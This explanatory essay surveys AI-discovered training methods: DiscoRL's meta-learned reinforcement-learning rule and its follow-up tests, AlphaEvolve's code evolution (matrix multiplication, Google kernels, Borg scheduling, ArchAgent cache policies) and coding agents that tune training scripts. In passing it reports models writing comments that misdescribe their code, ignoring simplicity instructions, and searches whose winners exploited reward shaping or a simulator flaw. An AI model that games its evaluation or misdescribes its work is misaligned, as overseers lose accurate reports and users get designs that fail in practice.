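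Suppose an agent expects 5 more points, then earns 1 point and now expects another 6. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, the target for the earlier prediction is 1 + 6 = 7, so training moves that prediction from 5 towards 7. Using a later prediction to correct an earlier one is called bootstrapping. The last action turned out 2 points better than expected, so the algorithm also makes that action more likely.

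People decided that reinforcement learning agents should predict value, and they wrote the formulas for the targets. DiscoRL instead uses a search to determine much of what agents predict and how their targets are computed. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes the method.

### How DiscoRL learns a rule

Besides its policy, each agent outputs two lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. One depends only on what the agent observes, and the other also depends on a possible action. The search has to find something useful for the agents to predict with these numbers.

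A second network, the meta-network, sets the targets. Its input is a short stretch of play, including the agent's outputs, the rewards and whether the game ended. It processes the stretch backwards, so the target for each moment can depend on what happened afterwards. Training then changes the agent's weights to reduce

loss = D(target policy, policy) + D(target predictions, predictions) + extra terms

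where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the agent chooses left and right with probability 0.5 each and the targets are 0.7 and 0.3, then D is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.08. It falls to zero when the policy matches the target.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. To improve them, DeepMind trained a large population of agents, each in its own game but all with the same meta-network, and computed a meta-gradient:

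meta-gradient ≈ (effect of the rule's weights on the agent's weights) × (effect of the agent's weights on its reward)

Suppose each unit increase in one of the rule's weights would have raised an agent's weight by 0.1, and each unit increase in the agent's weight raises the agent's reward by 5. The meta-gradient is then 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is positive, so the rule's weight should go up. The real calculation does this for every weight and averages over the agents.

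It also covers only a window of recent updates instead of an agent's whole life, because working backwards through a very long run takes a lot of memory and causes the same gradient problems that learned optimizers have. After meta-training, the rule's weights stay fixed, and people can use the rule like any other algorithm to train new agents.

### Results

The first version, Disco57, was learned from the 57 Atari games that researchers have used as a standard benchmark for over a decade. It scored 13.86 on those games, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper. The score divides the agent's gain over random play by a human player's gain. For example, if random play earns 100 points in a game, a person earns 1,100 and the agent earns 14,000, the agent's normalized score is (14,000 − 100) /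 (1,100 − 100) = 13.9. The 13.86 is an interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results before averaging, so a few extreme games can't dominate it.

That was higher than the published scores of hand-designed rules, including MuZero, an earlier DeepMind algorithm that learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. Disco57 also took less computing time than MuZero.

The agents in this test were new, but the rule had been learned on the same 57 games. People had also spent years refining their own algorithms on Atari, so this flaw may be less serious than it sounds. The results in other games are more convincing. The table draws on the project page and the reader's notes. ProcGen is a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of 30 tasks in 3D worlds. Crafter is a simple survival game, NetHack is a notoriously hard dungeon game, and Sokoban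 is a box-pushing puzzle.

| Games | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | used in meta-training; 13.86 | used in meta-training; about the same |
| ProcGen | new; beat published methods | used in meta-training; better |
| DMLab-30 | new | used in meta-training; better |
| Crafter | new; competitive | new; human level |
| NetHack | new; equal to third place in a 2021 contest | new; better |
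| Sokoban | new | new; close to MuZero |

Many NetHack contestants had built in knowledge of the game, such as extra rewards for useful subtasks. Disco57's agents had none of that.

Meta-training Disco57 took 1,024 TPU cores for 64 hours. Disco103 took 2,048 cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. That is around 4 per cent of what VeLO took, even counting each core as a whole chip. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equivalent to three ordinary training runs on each. The *Nature* paper presents this as efficient compared with designing algorithms by hand, and it is, although the figure doesn't include what it took to get the method working.

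### More games, better rules

The wide reading of the bitter lesson predicts that learned learning algorithms will improve with more computation and experience. DiscoRL fits this prediction better than VeLO did. Oh and colleagues report that its performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience.

The researchers' main example is Disco103, which was trained on ProcGen and DMLab-30 as well as the 57 Atari games, for a total of 103 environments. It did better than Disco57 on every benchmark except Atari. The improvements on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are weak evidence of generalization, because Disco103 was trained on them. The improvements on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are stronger evidence, because neither rule was trained on those. But Disco103 also used nearly twice as many core-hours, so comparing the two rules can't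 separate the effects of variety and computation. Two data points are also too few to show how long the improvement would continue.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forerunner of DiscoRL called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). Like DiscoRL, LPG used a backward-running network to set targets for a policy and for predictions without assigned meanings. It was trained on toy environments, mostly small grids in which an agent collected objects, and it beat A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of them. It then reached what the paper calls "non-trivial performance" on Atari, which was surprising after such simple training but well short of a record. Five years later, DiscoRL set the record using the same basic idea, with real games and far more computation.

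The 2025 method improved on LPG partly through scale and partly by putting human knowledge back in, as Celo2 did with normalized updates. LPG had no value function, but its 30 predictions gradually came to encode something like one, along with a way of bootstrapping it. DiscoRL's agents have a value function from the start, because people decided there was no need to rediscover it. That left the unassigned predictions free for other things.

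### What is inside the rule

DeepMind examined what agents trained with Disco57 learned to predict. The predictions often spiked shortly before important events, such as a large reward. They also carried information about the future entropy of the policy, meaning how evenly the agent would spread its probability over the available actions. The predictions depended on different parts of the screen from those that mattered most to the policy and the value function, so they weren't simply copies of either.

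When the researchers also altered the agents' later predictions, the targets for earlier moments changed a lot, so the rule was bootstrapping with quantities that no textbook algorithm uses. Researchers have learned more about this rule than about VeLO, but there is still no formula for the targets, and nobody can say what each number in the predictions represents.

Disco103 has had less scrutiny, and *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) calls its update machinery "an uninspected black box". That machinery includes a memory that persists across updates throughout an agent's training. Luo studied this memory by interfering with it, mainly in Catch, a tiny game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball.

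In one experiment, Luo multiplied the rewards in the game Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, which changes the numbers that enter the rule but not the best strategy. With its memory working, Disco103 learned the game well across the whole range. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, the rule learned well only with factors from 1 to 1,000. So in Catch, the memory helps the rule cope with very small rewards. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, resetting the memory made no such difference.

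Luo then gave new agents the memory of an agent that had trained with rewards at the opposite extreme. On a scale where 1 is perfect play, new agents with tiny rewards scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if Luo held it fixed. Memories from agents with the right reward size gave about 0.9 either way. So carrying the rule's memory from one job to another is risky if something prevents it from updating.

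Another of Luo's tests shows how easy it is to give a learned rule too much credit. When the controls in Catch suddenly switched direction, Disco103 recovered faster than DQN, a classic hand-designed algorithm. But DQN was still learning from a large store of old experience, most of it from before the switch. After Luo cut the store to the same size as Disco103's, DQN recovered slightly faster, so Disco103's advantage had come from the data each method kept.

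People have occasionally turned an opaque rule into a readable one. Luo mentions Discovered Policy Optimisation, for which Chris Lu and colleagues studied a learned function in 2022 and wrote a short formula that did the same job. That function had no memory, and DiscoRL's network is far more complex, so doing the same for DiscoRL would be much harder, and nobody has done it yet.

### A readable alternative

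Searches for reinforcement-learning rules can also work directly on code. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite up to five components of standard programs, such as the part that computes targets. The evolved programs outperformed the originals on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 32 to 84 per cent depending on the algorithm.

Some of the starting programs were weak. When the search began from good open-source code, the median gain over nine tasks was 2.6 per cent. The team picked each winner by its score on three runs and then reported the same runs, so small gains may partly be luck. On one robot task the average score rose 141-fold, but only because one of the three runs succeeded. It scored 2,887, while the other two scored 2.9 and 3.9.

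Readable code did help the researchers find out what had gone wrong. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the search gained only 1.4 per cent. The researchers could see that three of the winning program's five components were unchanged, and that it still used an ordinary squared-error loss, which nearly all the other winners had replaced. They concluded that the search had barely explored, restarted it from better code and gained 27 per cent. Inspecting 754,778 weights would not have given them that clue. However, these searches produced a program for one task at a time (though some programs transferred), whereas DiscoRL is a single rule for many games.

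### What people still designed

DiscoRL's search determined much more of the learning rule than a search that fills in a single formula, but people still made many of the choices. They designed the agents' networks, the value function and an additional prediction about the policy. They decided that the rule should set targets and that agents should approach those targets by reducing a Kullback–Leibler divergence. They also chose the meta-gradient method, the training games and their rewards.

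These decisions limit what the search can find. For example, DiscoRL's agents choose one basic action at a time, and the meta-network can only change what they learn to output. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, October 2026) describes Wayfarer, a human-designed agent that learns skills such as crossing a room and can choose a whole skill as a single decision. Among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, it has the best results on ten of the hardest Atari games. That doesn't rank it against DiscoRL, but DiscoRL's search could not have added such skills unless somebody had first designed the agents to support them. Lion's search had the same limitation with matrix multiplication.

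### Tests away from home

*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, November 2026) reports a large set of experiments in which several agents learn together. This is hard for any learning rule because each agent's surroundings change as the others learn, and Disco103 had previously run only on games with a single learner. The experiments mainly compare Disco103 with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, the hand-designed algorithm that many people use by default.

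When used as a direct replacement, Disco103 had lower average returns over training than MAPPO in all 24 paired runs, eight on each of three tasks. It did better than IPPO, a simpler hand-designed method, on one of the three tasks.

Longer training helped Disco103. In a task where each agent must reach its own goal, it was far behind MAPPO after 131,000 steps but slightly ahead after a million, with an average return of 1.83 against 1.74. Luo and Li stress this reversal, but in one of their two statistical tests the lead falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Disco103's teams also finished the task in only 68 per cent of episodes, against 95 per cent for MAPPO's, so a user would probably prefer MAPPO. Disco103's agents apparently collected reward for getting close to their goals without both arriving.

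In the cooking game Overcooked, MAPPO scored 18.5 with the partner it had trained with, and Disco103 scored 2.8. With ten unfamiliar partners, Disco103 scored 10.0 and MAPPO 3.0. MAPPO's agents had settled into fixed routes and spent 28 per cent of the time colliding with unfamiliar partners or blocking them, compared with 13 per cent for Disco103's. But Disco103's agents had not learned to cooperate with strangers. With unfamiliar partners, both methods' agents scored lower than they had before training, Disco103's by 3.4 points and MAPPO's by 9.8.

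The agents used to meta-train DiscoRL trained for 20 to 200 million steps, so the million steps in these runs may be too few for the rule to work well. Still, the experiments show that people can't simply swap it in for a hand-designed method in a new setting.

In *GREMLIN*, another November study, Gaspard (2026) tested whether people need to supply the training games by replacing them with games made from random neural networks. In each game, the state is a list of 32 numbers, the agent has four actions, and one random network determines what happens next. Half of the reward depends on matching the choices of a second random network, and half on the score a third network gives the resulting state. A computer could generate any number of such games, so the supply of games would no longer limit meta-training, although this experiment used only sixteen.

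Gaspard, an independent researcher, then meta-trained a rule from scratch using DiscoRL's method with smaller agents. This took about 616 GPU-hours. The agents took 225 million steps in total, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57. The table shows average scores on six ordinary games after 4 million steps of training. Higher scores are better, including the negative scores for Acrobot.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
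|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six, and on twenty generated games, four of which it hadn't trained on. So training a rule on random games can improve it for real ones. But GREMLIN lost to DQN on every game in the table, and it was unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents trained with the untrained rule. Gaspard made only one meta-training run, so it is unclear whether more would close the gap.

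The Disco103 column is more surprising. A rule with record-level Atari results lost on four of the six games to DQN, which DeepMind introduced in 2013, and in Breakout it barely improved on an untrained rule. The set-up explains at least some of this. The agents were tiny, and for the Atari games they received the console's memory contents instead of pictures. The learned rules also used one fixed step size, which may not have suited such small networks, while DQN's settings were more conventional for agents of this kind. Even so, someone choosing an algorithm for a small project would learn more from this table than from the Atari record. DiscoRL's advantage seems to depend on large agents and long training, which is the opposite of VeLO's problem and less of a drawback if the aim is frontier AI.

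### Language models

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a language model with DiscoRL. Reinforcement learning is now a standard stage after pretraining, but people designed its main algorithms, PPO and GRPO, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question, then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that score above the group's average. Part of its appeal is its simplicity, since it needs no separate network to predict value.

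The closest thing to a trial is a hobby project. In the forum post *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, the programmer who converted Disco103 explains that they did so to experiment with training language models. The post gives no results.

Applying Disco103 directly to language models would be awkward. An Atari agent has at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses each token from a list of perhaps 100,000. Disco103's agents output 600 predictions with no preassigned meaning for each possible action, which comes to up to 10,800 numbers per step in Atari but would be about 60 million per token of text. Making predictions only for the few likeliest tokens would avoid this, but the released rule wasn't trained that way. Language models also often get a single reward at the end of a long answer, and they start from a policy that is already good and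 that people don't want to change too much. The agents used to train DiscoRL started from scratch and played games with frequent rewards.

A learned rule for language models is still possible, but it would probably need meta-training on language models themselves, and each practice run would take far more compute than one on an Atari game. DeepMind has released the code and Disco103's weights under an open licence, so other laboratories could at least adapt the existing rule to small language models and compare it with a well-tuned GRPO.

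## AlphaEvolve, a system that evolves code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves ordinary computer programs. Language models rewrite a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the good versions become starting points for more rewriting. Google now runs some of the resulting programs throughout its data centres, so they show what kind of AI-made design a company is willing to rely on. But most of them make an existing computation more efficient and don't change how a neural network learns.

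### The loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose user must supply a complete starting program and a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude, but it must include comments that mark the parts AlphaEvolve may change. The user can also add background material, such as equations or research papers.

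At each step, AlphaEvolve takes a program from its database and puts it into a prompt, along with some other programs that did well and their scores. A language model replies with an edit, giving the exact lines to replace and the new lines. AlphaEvolve makes the edit and runs the new program on an easy test, then on harder ones if it does well. It then adds the program and its scores to the database. The first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster model, to supply many ideas and Gemini 2.0 Pro to supply fewer but better ones.

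If the database favoured only the highest scores, AlphaEvolve would soon be rewriting near-copies of one program. To avoid this, it borrows from two older methods. One sorts programs into categories, for example by length, and keeps the best in each. The other develops several populations separately and sometimes copies a good program from one to another. A middling program with an unusual idea can therefore survive long enough for a later edit to make it useful.

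Lion's search changed lines at random, but a language model makes the kind of change a programmer might try. In an illustration by Novikov and colleagues, the program trains an image classifier, and the model suggests two textbook changes, adding layers and replacing Adam with AdamW. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes even AlphaEvolve's more creative edits to the vast amount of code and research in the models' pretraining data. Because the proposals are much better than random ones, a few thousand can be enough, so AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing each one.

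Novikov and colleagues also tested whether the evolutionary part matters by comparing the full system, on two mathematical problems, with a version that gave the language model the same starting program every time. The full system did clearly better, averaged over three runs. Removing the background material from the prompt also made results worse, as did using only a small language model, which they tried on just one of the problems.

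### From Adam to 48 multiplications

The best-known result concerns multiplying two four-by-four matrices. The school method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Splitting each four-by-four matrix into two-by-two blocks and using his method both to combine the blocks and to multiply them takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method of this kind that used fewer multiplications and worked for ordinary numbers.

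Such a method is a list of terms. Each term adds up some entries of the first matrix and some of the second, multiplies the two sums, and adds the result to certain entries of the answer. Each term has 48 coefficients, which determine the entries it uses and their weights. A method with 48 terms therefore has 2,304 coefficients, all of which must be exactly right.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for these numbers. The starting program set them at random and used Adam to reduce the squared difference between what the list computed and the true product. Gradient descent tends to end at values like 0.498, so the test rounded every number to the nearest whole or half number. A program's score depended on the fewest terms it succeeded with and how often it succeeded with that many from different random starts.

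The final program was 15 mutations away from the first. AdamW had replaced Adam, and the initial numbers were a fifth as large. The loss had a new penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number. The penalty started small, so that the search could explore freely, and grew over the run. The program also pulled numbers beyond a limit back towards it, so with a limit of 2, 3 became 2.1. The limit rose and fell every 2,000 steps. The number of adjustable settings had risen from two to thirteen. The final program found a list of 48 terms, using complex numbers.

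Anyone who knows Python can read the program, but the language model's comments are not a reliable guide to it. One block, labelled "hallucination loss", replaces some of the numbers at random, supposedly to encourage exploration. But the program has already computed the product it will compare with the target, so the replacements can't affect the main error. They only exempt some numbers from the later penalties for one step. Another block is described as adding noise to the gradient but adds it to the numbers themselves, and the next block adds noise to them again. These lines may help by accident, or they may be leftovers. Novikov and colleagues' published tests remove parts of AlphaEvolve, not parts of this program, so they don't show which of the changes made the difference.

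It hardly matters how strange the program that found the 48 terms is, because anyone can check them by algebra. People can test an optimizer for language models only by training models with it and seeing what happens, so a part of the optimizer that nobody understands is a much bigger risk.

Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubted that the 48-term method had much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the method could need from 50 to 144 multiplications for matrices of ordinary numbers. Jean-Guillaume Dumas and colleagues soon published a version without complex numbers, which removed this objection. But the method still saves only one multiplication in 49 and requires a complicated pattern of additions, and Novikov and colleagues don't list it among the improvements that Google uses.

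Davis also asked how much human time and how many failed attempts lay behind the successes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) partly answers this. Experts using AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems put in significant effort over many months, because the usual mathematical statement of a problem often didn't lead the system to a valid solution. They had to find out by trial and error which constraints and scores worked.

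### AlphaTensor and FunSearch

DeepMind had already worked on the same matrix problem with AlphaTensor, whose answers were lists of numbers. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search into a game in which each move added one term and lost the player one point. A neural network learned to choose the moves. It found a four-by-four method with 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. People could verify a list, but it came with no explanation. They did learn something from the number of lists. Mathematicians had known only one 49-term method for ordinary numbers, which was to apply Strassen's method twice, and AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 that were different in substance. According to Davis, DeepMind has conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead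 end, because the team couldn't extend it beyond matrix multiplication.

FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's direct predecessor, produced short programs, and people learned more from those. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. The language model wrote only a function that ranked the points, usually 10 to 20 lines long, and a fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would put three in a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The researchers noticed that the function checked whether the same value appeared in mirrored positions, which helped them write out the construction by hand. On a related problem, FunSearch raised a known bound from 2.2180 to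 2.2184. The researchers saw that the function behind this result treated certain groups of coordinates alike, so they searched only for solutions with that symmetry. This raised the bound to 2.2202, a larger gain than the original function had brought.

AlphaEvolve's matrix result, like AlphaTensor's, is a long list of numbers. The search program that found it is readable, but nobody has drawn an insight from that program comparable to the symmetry in FunSearch's. FunSearch also had a built-in preference for shorter programs. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines at once, which lets it take on bigger problems but makes people less likely to spot the idea behind a solution.

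### What Google put to use

The table shows the engineering results that Novikov and colleagues report. A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini | rule written by experts | 23% faster on average; 1% less training time |
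| Attention kernel for running a transformer | code already optimized by a compiler | 32% faster |
| Code before and after that attention kernel | the same | 15% faster |
| Scheduling of jobs in data centres | rule Google was already using | recovers 0.7% of computing capacity |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | highly optimized existing circuit | removes unnecessary bits |

The first kernel splits a large matrix multiplication into tiles small enough for the chip to handle efficiently. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the hardware, and AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks it. Novikov and colleagues used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half to test the result, so the gain isn't limited to shapes the search had already tried. Making the kernel 23 per cent faster cuts total training time by only 1 per cent because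 the kernel accounts for about a twentieth of that time. The work took days instead of several months, though Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the usual time as weeks.

Gemini thus helped to speed up its own training. However, Google would need about 70 successive savings of 1 per cent to halve the time, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. The faster kernel also performs the same multiplication as before, so Gemini learns the same things slightly sooner. The other improvements in the table likewise make the engineering around the learning algorithm better without changing the algorithm itself.

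The circuit result is weaker than it looks, because Google's chip-design software independently found the same saving at a later stage. A newer circuit design may be more important. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year after the launch, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs, but the update gives no figures for it. The update also reports that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. That would be a big result, but the update doesn't give the baseline or specify whether AlphaEvolve changed the software, architecture or training method. Outsiders can now run their own tests. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists several open-source systems of the same kind, and Vuskovic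 and Nawalgaria (2025) note in an updated post that AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026.

### Why the developers wanted code

The scheduling rule is the clearest example of a company choosing a readable design over an opaque one. Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres, can waste capacity when a machine runs out of processor time but still has free memory, or the reverse. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that ranks the machines on which a job would fit:

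score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 5 cores and 64 gigabytes free, c is 0.8, m is 0.25 and the score is about −4.6. Borg ranks the first machine higher. The job would have left the second with 48 gigabytes of free memory but only one free core.

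Google had also considered using deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do the ranking. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and had advantages in "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". They don't give the neural network's score. Since the readable code also performed better, the choice doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

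FunSearch's developers gave similar reasons, noting that neural networks usually need special hardware and are notoriously hard to verify against a specification. AlphaEvolve proposed its change to the TPU circuit in Verilog, the language that chip designers already use. Novikov and colleagues think this makes the designers more likely to trust and adopt the change.

These reasons apply less strongly to training methods. An optimizer runs on AI chips anyway, and Celo2's small network was hardly slower than Adam. A bad optimizer ruins one training run, which is very expensive at the largest scale, but a bad scheduling rule could disrupt every service Google runs. A company might therefore accept an opaque optimizer for a smaller gain than it would require from an opaque scheduler.

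Even the scheduling rule is not fully explained. The two ratios, m/c and c/m, clearly penalize a bad match between a job and a machine. But the first two terms favour machines with plenty of room, whereas a common rule of thumb for packing is to use the fullest container that still has space. Novikov and colleagues describe the function as tailored to Google's workloads but don't say why spreading jobs out works well there. They rely on measurements, first in a simulator with recent data that the search hadn't used, and then across all of Google's machines.

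### ArchAgent's cache policies

A later project at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, found that longer programs are harder to understand. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to design rules for a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds data the processor is likely to need again. When the cache is full, a replacement policy decides what to discard. The simplest common policy, LRU, discards whatever has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, which people designed in 2022, predicts when the processor will next need each block of data and discards the one it will need last.

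ArchAgent started from Mockingjay's code and tested each new policy in a simulator. The table shows how much faster the simulated processor ran with each policy than with LRU. Prefetching means loading data before a program needs it.

| Programs | Prefetching | Best human policy | ArchAgent | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC 2006, a standard benchmark | no | Mockingjay, 11.4% | 12.2% | 18 days |
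| SPEC 2006 | yes | Mockingjay, 7.0% | 8.0% | same search |
| Google's own workloads | no | SHiP, 3.0% | 6.1% | 2 days |
| Google's own workloads | yes | SHiP, 2.9% | 8.2% | same search |

People had been competing on SPEC for years, and gains were getting smaller. Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor by 1.6 points without prefetching and 1.2 with it. ArchAgent's margins over Mockingjay are about half the first figure and slightly below the second. Gupta and colleagues asked the designers of earlier policies how long their work had taken and concluded that ArchAgent was three to five times faster. ArchAgent's margin is larger on Google's workloads, partly because the human policies suited them poorly. With prefetching, Mockingjay was 9.5 per cent slower than LRU on those workloads. All the results come from simulation, and the final tests used longer stretches of the same programs as the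 search, so they don't show how the policies would do on new programs.

The policy for SPEC, Policy31, adds four mechanisms to Mockingjay. One of them, which ArchAgent named Hawks and Doves, counts up to three uses of each block and makes frequently used blocks harder to discard. For example, if Mockingjay estimates that the processor will need a block again in 10 units of time, and each use subtracts 2, a block with three uses is treated as if the processor would need it in 4. Each mechanism is easy to follow by itself, but the researchers had to switch them on one at a time to find out what each contributed. Hawks and Doves and one other mechanism accounted for most of the gain. The other two helped only when all four were present. Gupta and colleagues expect this kind of checking by hand to remain a "key bottleneck".

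Some early policies involved thousands of changed lines and were hard to understand, and the language models sometimes ignored instructions to keep things simple. The team therefore penalized long programs and had a separate checker reject those over a length limit, which made the surviving policies easier to explain. People had to ask for readability and enforce it, because writing the policies in a programming language did not guarantee it.

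Policy31 also contains 13 constants, such as the size of the bonus for each use. The team later had ArchAgent adjust only these constants, separately for each program in the benchmark, and gained another 1.5 per cent on average. The original values were evidently a compromise that happened to suit these programs. An engineer can read the constants but has no theory for working out better ones for a new workload, so has to search again.

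A high score could also be false. Policy12 seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3 to 4 per cent, but its advantage came from a flaw in the simulator. When the policy sent new data past the cache, the data vanished, which saved the processor the work of storing it. On a real chip, the policy would have lost people's data. A check in the simulator should have caught the error, but the compiler had removed it to make the simulations faster.

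### Evolving ways to learn

Code evolution can also produce training methods. The matrix program is a small example, because AlphaEvolve redesigned the loss, optimizer and schedule of a gradient-descent search. RLDiscover did the same for reinforcement learning in 2026, and ASI-Arch applied a related method to architectures.

Google has also used AlphaEvolve to design parts of AI systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using it on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect misuse. Probes suit this kind of search because they are tiny next to Gemini, so AlphaEvolve can train and test a great many of them. Starting from a simple probe that used attention, the search produced new probe architectures. The researchers typically had to start with a small run, work out why results on new data lagged behind the score that AlphaEvolve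 was optimizing, and fix the test before a larger run. They also warn of strange effects late in a search.

Each test takes far more computing in pretraining. At 100 hours of computing per candidate, 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours, and 100 hours is still very little by the standards of commercial training. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) reports an approach that needs less computing, in which a single agent changed one thing about Muon at a time instead of evolving a population. After more than 40 experiments on a language model with 124 million parameters, its best version had a perplexity about 5 per cent lower than Muon's and 8 per cent lower than AdamW's. Its loss was about 0.05 lower than Muon's, which is a useful gain if it lasts at larger sizes. But the new version needs as much memory as AdamW, while Muon needs less, and in Wen and colleagues' benchmark such leads often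 shrank as models grew. *OPTScientist* (2026) also addresses pretraining, using several agents to search for optimizer programs for transformers.

AlphaEvolve's language model has to propose each edit in a single reply. It can't first run the code, look at an error or compare two ideas, as the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents points out. In March 2026 NVIDIA introduced AVO, which replaces that single reply with a coding agent that can do all three before submitting a program.

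## Language-model agents asked to invent training methods

AlphaEvolve uses a loop written by people to choose which program to rewrite next and how to test it. A coding agent can make those choices itself. Someone can give it a training script, a GPU and an instruction to improve the result, then let it work unsupervised for days.

Several groups asked language-model agents to invent training methods in 2026, and two results from October seem to conflict. In one test, the best agent matched human experts' scores with less than half as much experimental computation. In the other, agents with far more computation achieved at most 15 per cent of the gain from a single human invention.

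### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who wrote nanochat, let an agent edit the 630 lines of code that train a small language model. The agent changed something, trained for five minutes, kept the change if the loss fell, and tried again. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same changes made training 11 per cent faster on a somewhat larger model. Most of the changes adjusted existing parts, such as the constants in the AdamW optimizer, so a person could read each one and test it separately.

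Some critics said automatic tuning had existed for years. Karpathy replied that the old architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code and learn from its earlier experiments.

Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, compared autoresearch with some of those older methods. They took 14 adjustable settings from Karpathy's script, including step sizes and the number of layers, and let the older methods tune only those. Every method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, averaged over three searches.

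| Method | What it could change | Best loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting point | nothing | 0.991 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with a mid-sized open model | any code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | any code | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical method from 2011 | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

TPE uses past trials to estimate which settings tend to do well. Its lead over the better agent is about a tenth of the usual variation between searches, so the two effectively tied. That is a poor result for the agent, which could rewrite the whole program but did no better than a method that tuned 14 numbers. In Centaur, which did best, a classical method runs the search and shares its running estimates with a language model, which can overrule it on 30 per cent of the trials.

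The agent was good at tuning in this setup, but Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and five-minute runs are usually too short to show the benefit of ideas that help late in training.

### Tuning or changing how a model learns

A new learning rule would be more useful than a tuned setting, because every later training run could use it. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents invent such a rule. They chose ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm, and gave an agent four hours on one GPU to improve the code. Then they ran the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agent never had access to.

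To combine ten different measures, Chi and colleagues gave 0.1 to the algorithm that came with the project and 1 to a perfect result. Anything better than the original algorithm gets

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − original) / (perfect − original)

In one project, the original code produced a model that followed 42.4 per cent of instructions. Claude Opus 5 raised this to 62.2 per cent, a gain of 19.8 percentage points out of a possible 57.6. Its score was therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 19.8 / 57.6, or about 0.41.

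The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250. Those numbers sound worse than they are, because nobody could reach a perfect result on most of the tasks, and Chi and colleagues didn't test human experts for comparison. The 124 attempts that scored below 0.1 are more informative, because a score that low means the attempt left the project worse off.

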